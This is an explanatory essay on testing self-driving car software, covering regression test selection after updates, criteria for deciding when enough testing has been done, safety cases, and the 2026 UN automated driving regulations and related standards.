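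Training doesn't prevent an updated model from failing on examples the previous version got right, because it only reduces the average error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this doesn't constrain the result on any particular example. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), even a confident, correct answer can become wrong when the boundary between two categories shifts slightly.

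Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip in this way:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1{old version right, new version wrong}

Suppose the old version fails 500 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 400. The update may have fixed 100 and broken none, or fixed 300 and broken 200. The pass rate rises from 95% to 96% either way, so the tester has to compare the two versions scenario by scenario to find any that broke. It is hard to predict which scenarios will change result. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models answering mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and found none that worked across all updates.

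The safest response to a change is to rerun every test. At two minutes per simulation, 10,000 scenarios take 333 hours on one simulator, and running each ten times to allow for flaky results takes 139 days. A company with 100 simulators can run every scenario once in under four hours, so the time needed for simulation depends mostly on hardware. Track tests are much harder to run in parallel. When owners decline some updates, there are also more versions to test. In Bombarda and colleagues' example, five updates to two functions produce 11 new combinations.

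### Ebert and Weyrich's six steps

Ebert and Weyrich's procedure for choosing tests automatically has six steps, illustrated here with an update to the braking controller of a car with separate modules:

1. Model each component and the dependencies between them. The planner sends the controller a target speed, for example, and the controller operates the brakes.
2. Develop a test strategy that can adapt to the situation. It might always include pedestrian emergencies and add other tests when there is time.
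3. Identify the change, which here is confined to the braking controller.
4. Combine the models of the components that matter for this change, such as the controller, planner and brakes.
5. Automatically analyse the effects. Gentler braking lengthens stopping distances, which affects emergency stops and following distances but not the reading of signs.
6. Automatically select the tests that give the necessary coverage with the least effort.

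The first and fourth steps require specifications of each component and of how it should interact with the others. Outsiders rarely have these, so the method is grey-box testing, although Ebert and Weyrich place intelligent validation in the black-box column of their grid. The method suits the systems they describe, in which many control units each have a known function. They do not report how many failures the selection misses.

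The method fails when the dependencies run through a neural network. If one network does all the perception and planning, the dependency model has a single component, so the analysis shows only that any of the car's behavior may have changed. In a modular car with a retrained perception network, the model shows that the planner uses the list of objects, but not which objects are now missing from it. Some dependencies also run through the outside world. A car that brakes more gently reaches a junction in a different position, so its camera captures a different view, but no software diagram connects the brakes to the camera.

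Ebert and Weyrich acknowledge in the same article that classic regression testing will not work for neural networks. Ebert, Bajaj and Weyrich (2022), in *Testing Software Systems*, described "cognitive testing", which learns rules about traffic situations, builds test cases according to their severity and likelihood, and selects those that suit the scope of the retest. Someone still has to decide that scope, which is the hard part for a learned system.

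### Starting with the narrowest passes

Robustness scores let a tester choose which tests to rerun without a dependency model. CRISP, a method from Bombarda and colleagues, first reruns the tests that the old version passed by the smallest margins. The researchers tried it on simulated cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicles. The original software passed all 224 tests, and the researchers then made five changes to it.

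When a change limited cruise control to 10% of its braking force, 46 of 133 tests failed. With failures that common, CRISP reached the first one on the third test, no better than random order. When another change made lane keeping respond less to upcoming bends, only 7 of 91 tests failed. CRISP found a failure immediately, while random order took 13 tests on average. CRISP is therefore most useful when an update causes only a few tests to fail.

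CRISP can also skip tests. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the others. At the most aggressive setting, this missed none of the failures after one update but 68% after another, in which the lane-keeping controller planned 7 steps ahead instead of 30. Skipping tests saved at most 30% of the time, too little to justify missing that many failures. Old margins are a good guide only if the scenarios that were hardest before the update are still the hardest after it, and retraining a network could easily change which ones are hardest.

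### Searching for differences between versions

Differential testing runs two versions of a system on the same scenarios and compares their behaviour. It needs no access to the system's internals, but a difference alone doesn't show which version is better. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines it with metamorphic relations in a tool called CoCoMagic.

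Each test consists of a source scenario and a perturbation, such as adding a pedestrian or making it rain. The relation might be that the car should drive more slowly after the change. Both versions drive the scenario with and without the perturbation, and CoCoMagic calculates

Diff = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

where E measures how badly a version breaks the relation, and is zero or negative if the version satisfies it. In one test, the car crossed an empty junction in clear weather, and the perturbation added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The old version stopped at a safe distance and scored zero. The new one kept its speed, passed close to the pedestrian and scored 1.14, so the difference was 1.14.

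CoCoMagic evolves the source scenarios and the perturbations as two separate groups. A scenario's score is the largest difference it has produced with any perturbation, and a perturbation's score is the largest it has produced with any scenario. The tool also keeps some dissimilar tests for variety and penalizes tests that differ too much from about 800 situations recorded in earlier simulated drives.

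The vertical bars in the formula make an improvement count as much as a deterioration. A tester would have to remove the bars to search only for places where the new version is worse.

The researchers compared the original InterFuser with a retrained copy in CARLA, running each search method ten times with 500 scenario evaluations per run. The average difference was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. CoCoMagic also usually found more distinct differences, but the genetic algorithm found more when the researchers counted only very dissimilar tests and included milder differences. A search took 7.4 hours on average.

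Some of the differences were due to chance. When the researchers reran the tests behind 412 initial alarms and took the median of three results, 53 alarms (12.9%) disappeared. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers started from recorded situations and penalized departures from them. This brought the tests 47% closer to the recordings, but reduced the number of distinct differences by 34% and their average size by 35%.

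CoCoMagic then summarizes its findings as simple rules, which engineers can use to decide where to test next. According to these rules, the retrained version tended to do worse when it was moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on its left, and better when it was moving slowly in the dark. The car-company practitioners consulted by Song and colleagues thought the method could support regression testing.

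A large difference between the two versions isn't necessarily dangerous. If the new version already drives slowly before the pedestrian appears, it may not slow down further, and CoCoMagic could mark the more cautious version as worse. CoCoMagic also misses any mistake that both versions make equally badly.

### Turning one failure into a family of tests

After engineers repair a failure, they need a test that shows whether it has come back. Rerunning the original scenario isn't enough, because if a car hit a van parked partly in its lane, the repair might work only for a van in exactly that position. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn one failure found by DriveFuzz into a family of variations with the same cause.

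The variations have to preserve the cause of the failure, not just its type, since two collisions can happen for unrelated reasons. In one case, the car collided with another road user in its path. A language model that was given only the scenario and the word "collision" wrote a variation in which the car ran a red light instead. When it was given a description of the cause, it wrote one that kept the original conflict.

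Bug2Scenario first collects the scenario, the broken rule and the recording of the run. A language model uses them to propose an explanation, which the tool reduces to a pattern with four parts: the objects involved, how they interacted, the resulting failure, and the conditions that every variation must keep. For the van, those conditions might be that it blocks some of the lane and that the route passes it.

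The language model then suggests changes to the road users, route or weather. It doesn't choose coordinates or judge the results. Fixed rules turn each suggestion into a file that DriveFuzz can run, and further checks reject impossible positions and routes. After the simulation, people compare the video and recordings with the original pattern and decide whether the cause is clearly the same, partly the same or different. If no variation clearly keeps the cause, the model gets the results and tries again.

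To get their starting failures, Cao and colleagues ran DriveFuzz on Autoware 1,000 times, and it recorded at least one failure in 169 runs. When they checked these runs by hand, 13 had different failure types from those recorded, and another 19 remained uncertain. Up to 32 of the 169 automatic labels (19%) were therefore wrong, so testers shouldn't build regression tests from labels alone. The audit doesn't show how many failures DriveFuzz missed in the other 831 runs. Of the 169 runs, 150 included red-light violations and only 23 included collisions.

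The researchers chose 30 of these failures and had six language models write one variation of each, with and without the cause pattern.

| Result, out of 180 variations | With the pattern | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke at least one rule | 94 | 87 |
| Clearly kept the original cause | 65 | 53 |
| Clearly or partly kept it | 99 | 80 |

The last row can exceed the first because some variations kept part of the dangerous interaction without breaking a rule. The pattern seems to help, but the evidence is modest. If it made no difference, a gap as large as 65 to 53 would occur about 10% of the time, and one as large as 99 to 80 about 1% of the time. Both percentages are probably too low, because the calculation treats the 180 pairs as independent although they come from only 30 failures.

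For nine of the failures, no model produced a variation that clearly kept the cause. Four more rounds with feedback solved three of them, all in the first two rounds. All nine involved more than one type of failure, and some had contradictory records, which longer prompts couldn't fix.

Cao and colleagues left out the most important step, which was to update Autoware and rerun the families, so they haven't shown that these tests catch returning faults better than the original scenarios do. A pass also needs checking, because if the updated car reaches the van's position a few seconds later and the van has already driven off, the test passes without testing the repair.

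### Choosing 200 scenarios out of 10,000

Suppose the old version passed all 10,000 stored scenarios, an update reduces the maximum braking from 8 to 6 m/s² for comfort, and there is time to rerun only 200 scenarios. The stopping distance grows from 12 to 16 metres at 50 km/h and from 48 to 64 metres at 100 km/h. Recordings of the old version's speed, braking and remaining gaps are enough to sort the scenarios.

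| Group | Scenarios | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, with a gap smaller than the extra stopping distance | 100 | All 100 |
| Other hard braking | 1,400 | 50 at random |
| No hard braking | 8,500 | 50 at random |

If 80 of the first 100 now fail, this selection finds all 80, whereas choosing all 200 tests at random would find one or two of them.

Fifty clean runs in each of the other groups rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so the second group could still contain roughly 80 failures and the third roughly 490. If the planner starts braking earlier, for example, other drivers might respond by cutting in. If this caused 30 crashes among the 8,500 scenarios without hard braking, fifty random tests of those scenarios would miss all 30 about 84% of the time.

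The sorting works because the engineers know what changed and can calculate its main effect. Neither is possible after retraining a network, so a team with enough simulators should rerun all 10,000 scenarios and use selection mainly for track tests. The stored scenarios may reflect the weaknesses of older versions, so the team should also spend some time searching for failures in the new one.

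## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Testers never run out of cases, because even a single pedestrian can cross a single road at infinitely many combinations of speed, timing and light. The practitioners Song and colleagues consulted ranked completeness among their most important open questions. Somebody has to decide when to stop testing, and every rule for deciding relies on an assumption about the untested cases.

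### Stopping at a probability threshold

One rule in the survey by Corso and colleagues is to stop testing when the estimated failure probability is below a chosen limit with high confidence. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 runs without a failure are enough. This rule addresses risk directly, but its result depends on the simulator and on the model of how common each disturbance is.

It is also easy to misuse. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so the system has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. After each failure, the team makes a repair that doesn't help and starts counting again from zero. Each attempt has the same 5% chance, so the chance of at least one clean set in 20 attempts is 64%. Some repairs work, so starting again is not always wrong, but a reviewer needs to know how many attempts came before the clean one.

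### Measuring how evenly the tests are spread

If nobody knows how common the disturbances are, testers can measure how well their tests fill the range of possible scenarios. One measure, dispersion, is the distance from the most isolated untested point to its nearest test. Another, star discrepancy, is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the whole space. In the usual version, every region starts from the same corner of the space.

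For example, a pedestrian may step out at any time from 0 to 10 seconds after the start, and the tester has five runs.

| Times tested | Dispersion | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 s | 1 s | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s | 5 s | 0.5 |

In the second row, a pedestrian who steps out at 10 seconds is 5 seconds from the nearest test. The first half of the range contains all the tests but only half the space, which gives a discrepancy of 0.5. Lower is better for both measures.

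Dispersion is hard to compute when there are many parameters, so Corso and colleagues also describe a version that averages over a grid and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score depends heavily on the grid, so a coverage percentage means little unless the reader knows which grid was used. The five tests in the first row score 100% on a grid with points at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, but 45% on a grid with a point at every whole second from 0 to 10.

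An even spread of tests can still miss a narrow failure. The obstacle bug that DriveFuzz found in Autoware appeared only within a 66-centimetre stretch of road, so tests a metre apart could have missed it. These measures also apply only to the parameters in the model.

### Waiting for coverage to level off

Testers can also measure what share of the simulated world's states, such as combinations of position and speed, the tests have reached. Many states may be impossible to reach, so this score might never get close to 100%. Corso and colleagues suggest stopping when additional tests barely increase the score.

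However, coverage also levels off when a search gets stuck. Random routes through CARLA's built-in maps could reach nearly every kind of straight road and junction before entering one of the two roundabouts. Coverage would level off, and the tester might stop without learning that the car can't handle a roundabout. Restarting the search from very different scenarios is an easy way to check for this.

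### The rate of new failure types

A tester who keeps finding new kinds of failure should probably continue. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number:

chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

If 1,000 runs have produced four failure types exactly once each, the estimate is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. Types that have occurred twice or more don't enter the formula.

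Exactly four of the 1,000 runs show a failure type that is absent from the other 999. This method works because the next run, if it is a random draw from the same source, should show a new failure type about as often.

At a 0.4% chance per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 comparable trips a day would have about 40 failures a day of types that never appeared in testing. The formula doesn't measure how serious they would be. The estimate is also imprecise, because a count of four typically varies by about two. Undiscovered failure types can remain even when the estimate is zero, since a type that occurs on average once in 500 runs has a 13.5% chance of not appearing in 1,000.

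The answer also depends on what counts as a type. Li and colleagues cite a set of 330 generated scenarios with 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that shouldn't have affected the car's driving. Counting every crash as its own type would give an estimate of 16%. Grouping them into four types would give zero if each type occurred at least twice.

The estimate is unreliable when earlier results determine the next test. Suppose 500 random runs reveal four failure types once each, giving an estimate of 0.8%, and a fuzzer then spends another 500 runs on variations of those four failures. Each type now has dozens of examples, so the estimate falls to zero, although the tester has learned nothing about the rest of the space. A search that rewards novelty can instead make the estimate too high. Testers can avoid both errors by finishing the search,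 freezing the software, and applying the formula only to a separate set of random runs, in which situations appear as often as they do in real use.

### Does a pass carry over to similar cases?

Coverage is useful only if passing one test is evidence about similar situations. Li and colleagues argue that current autopilots often don't meet this condition. They define two properties that testers usually take for granted. An autopilot is "rational" if, whenever it passes a hard test, it also passes easier versions of that test. It is "determinate" if, after passing a test, it would also pass when started from any state it went through during that test.

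Researchers tested eight open autopilots in simulated merges, lane changes and junctions. The car had to move in front of an approaching vehicle that had priority, with a stopped vehicle further along the car's route. More distance to either vehicle made the test easier. Five of the autopilots, Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, were not rational. In a separate example, LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the researchers added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference.

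None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. CARLA's built-in driver crossed a junction safely after starting at 5 m/s. When the researchers restarted it from a point in that run where it had been travelling at 6.3 m/s, it accelerated less and crashed. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods can't give testers strong enough guarantees unless developers design autopilots to have both properties.

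Their results better support the weaker conclusion that hard tests are still a good way to find faults, and that passing one is some evidence, but not proof, about easier cases. Unexpected failures on easier tests made up at most 7.3% of the tests in any type of scenario, while failures near the limit of what was possible reached 71.5%. The paper is also inconsistent about LMDrive. According to its text, every autopilot failed near the limit in at least two types of scenario, but its results table lists only one for LMDrive.

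Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. A delay before the brakes take full effect could account for the difference. At 27.5 m/s, a car covers 26 metres in 0.95 seconds, and a car that is already braking has no such delay. If this is the cause, the two starting states had the same speed but different brake pressures, and the tester could solve much of the problem by recording both.

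Li and colleagues also set a strict target of about one failure per 100 million hours. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, the death rate for human drivers is about 27 per 100 million hours. Testing might therefore show that a car is safer than human drivers even if it cannot show that the car meets the stricter target.

The criticism of mileage as evidence of safety is partly right. In a simple example, two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If that difference is spread evenly up to 100 metres either way, a car that never looks for traffic will get through 90% of the time. So a few thousand uneventful miles are weak evidence. But over hundreds of millions of miles, a fleet meets many real conflicts, and its crash rate reflects how it handled them.

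Testing should cover easier variations as well as the hardest case. This matters most for end-to-end systems, because Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how developers could guarantee rationality in them.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single stopping rule is enough, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. They break a broad claim into narrower ones, give evidence for each, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. *SACE*, the University of York's guide to safety cases for autonomous systems, starts with the operating context and what the system can do on its own.

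Suppose a company claims that its car stops for pedestrians on city streets in daylight. It has 3,000 simulated runs and 59 track runs without a failure, plus six months of supervised driving. The simulated runs support a low failure rate only if the simulator accurately reproduces the real car's braking and sensing, which the track runs can check. Both sets of tests assume that pedestrians behave as the scenarios describe, which recordings from the supervised driving can check. Using one kind of evidence to test the assumptions behind another is better than adding up the passes.

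Evidence from different tools can share a weakness. Suppose each of two simulators misses 10% of the real faults. If the misses were unrelated, only 1% of faults would be missed by both. But if half of each simulator's misses come from a condition that both leave out, such as low sun, at least 5% of faults are missed by both.

Tests that use the same scenario list can all miss the same hazard. A company might run 1,000 scenarios in two simulators and repeat 50 of them on a track. If the list doesn't include a child stepping out from behind a parked bus, none of the three sets of results will show how the system handles that situation. A reviewer should trace each piece of evidence back to its scenarios, simulator and software version before treating it as independent.

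### The 2026 UN rules

The United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also fit countries with other systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes the drafts, an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the Global Technical Regulation.

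Neither the global rules nor Regulation No. 185 automatically becomes law everywhere. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries must start a process to bring some or all of the global rules into national law, or give written reasons why they can't. Under the United Nations notice, Regulation No. 185 is still open to objections.

Under the rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, then monitor and report how it performs in service. Vehicles must also record safety-related data.

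The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Since nobody knows the crash rate of competent drivers, manufacturers will probably rely partly on reference-driver models and the assumptions built into them.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's requirements for test coverage. A manufacturer must explain how it finds and selects scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system faults. The safety case must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage, including at the limits of the domain.

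Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in claiming that miles driven are "not evidence". The passages it quotes include real-world testing as one of the three kinds of test. They also contain no numerical target, so a manufacturer could report 95% coverage of a short list of conditions, and the assessor would have to notice what the list omits.

An amendment summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, requires manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations. This is useful because a reviewer can compare the limitations with the safety claims. For instance, if the simulator doesn't model wet roads, its results can't support a claim about stopping in the rain.

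Assessors can also run confirmatory tests, including virtual ones. A proposed explanation of this rule on GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. In another proposal there, from the engineering organisation SAE, the purpose is to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests. Repeating the manufacturer's scenarios would catch false results but wouldn't reveal a missing scenario. SAE's proposal partly addresses this by letting assessors request additional scenarios.

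Regulators are still working on the rules. In October, Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. The European Commission presented warning signs that could help monitor cars in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested them on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. That is useful for choosing which recordings to review, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still come from normal driving.

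### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

The new rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single "bright-line" performance metric. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the focus on performance over prescriptive requirements.

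Fixed pass marks give every manufacturer the same test, let outsiders check the result, and spare the authority from judging a long argument written by the company that wants approval. But manufacturers can tune cars to known tests, as Euro NCAP's research suggests, and a short list of tests can't represent everything a car may encounter in a city.

A pass mark can also be unfair through chance alone. Suppose the rule is no failures in 59 runs. A car that fails 5% of runs has only about a 5% chance of passing, but a much better car that fails 1% of runs still has about a 45% chance of being rejected. More runs with a few permitted failures would separate the two cars better, but would cost more.

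A safety case can cover each car's own design and operating area, including conditions that no standard test contains, but the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence. Two authorities might also disagree about what counts as "reasonable" coverage, and a company could then look for the more lenient one.

The two approaches work better together. The EU's 2022 rules, on EUR-Lex, already supplement performance tests with manufacturers' documentation. An authority could require a small set of basic tests, vary some of them without notice, and use the safety case for everything else. It shouldn't approve a car that repeatedly hits pedestrians in a simple test, even if the safety case is good, or one that passes the test but has a weak safety argument for night driving.

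### Where the standards fit

The main standards address different aspects of a failure such as a camera system not detecting a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, so engineers would use it to examine whether the training data included enough low-sun examples. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, so a reviewer could use it to check whether the safety case considers sun glare.

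A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, covers design, testing and monitoring after release. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it applies to cars, trucks and buses that drive themselves in limited conditions, but not to systems already in development when it was published. None of these standards sets a universal number of tests after which a car counts as safe.

### Questions for a reviewer

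| Method | Question it answers | Typical false comfort | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How does the system behave in the conditions modelled? | Realistic pictures | The same scenarios run in reality; a list of what the simulator omits |
| Planned experiments and track tests | How does a particular condition affect behaviour? | One clean run per condition | Repeats, exact conditions and some unannounced variations |
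| Fuzzing | Can unusual inputs or scenes cause a failure? | A long search that found nothing | Distinct causes, false alarms and a comparison with random tests |
| Optimised search | Which plausible events cause a failure? | A "most likely" failure based on a poor traffic model | The source of the likelihoods; results on known failures withheld from the search |
| Failure-rate estimation | How often does the system fail? | A tiny margin of error | Data behind the disturbance model; a separate check of ordinary runs |
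| Penetration testing | Could these testers cause a failure with this time and access? | A report with no findings | Scope, hours, unsuccessful attempts and a second team |
| Real-world trials | How did the fleet perform where it drove? | Many miles on easy roads or old software | Results by place and version, including dangerous incidents without a crash |
| Retesting | Did an update break something? | A higher overall pass rate | Scenario-by-scenario changes and a random sample of the skipped tests |
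| Coverage measures | How much of the described scenario space did the tests reach? | A high percentage of a short list | The parameters, the grid and the conditions left out |
| Good-Turing estimate | How likely is the next run to show a new failure type? | No new types from a search that is stuck | Random runs on frozen software; the rule for separating types |
| Safety case | Does the evidence support the claim? | Many results that share one simulator or scenario list | The source of each result, the assumptions and any evidence against the claim |
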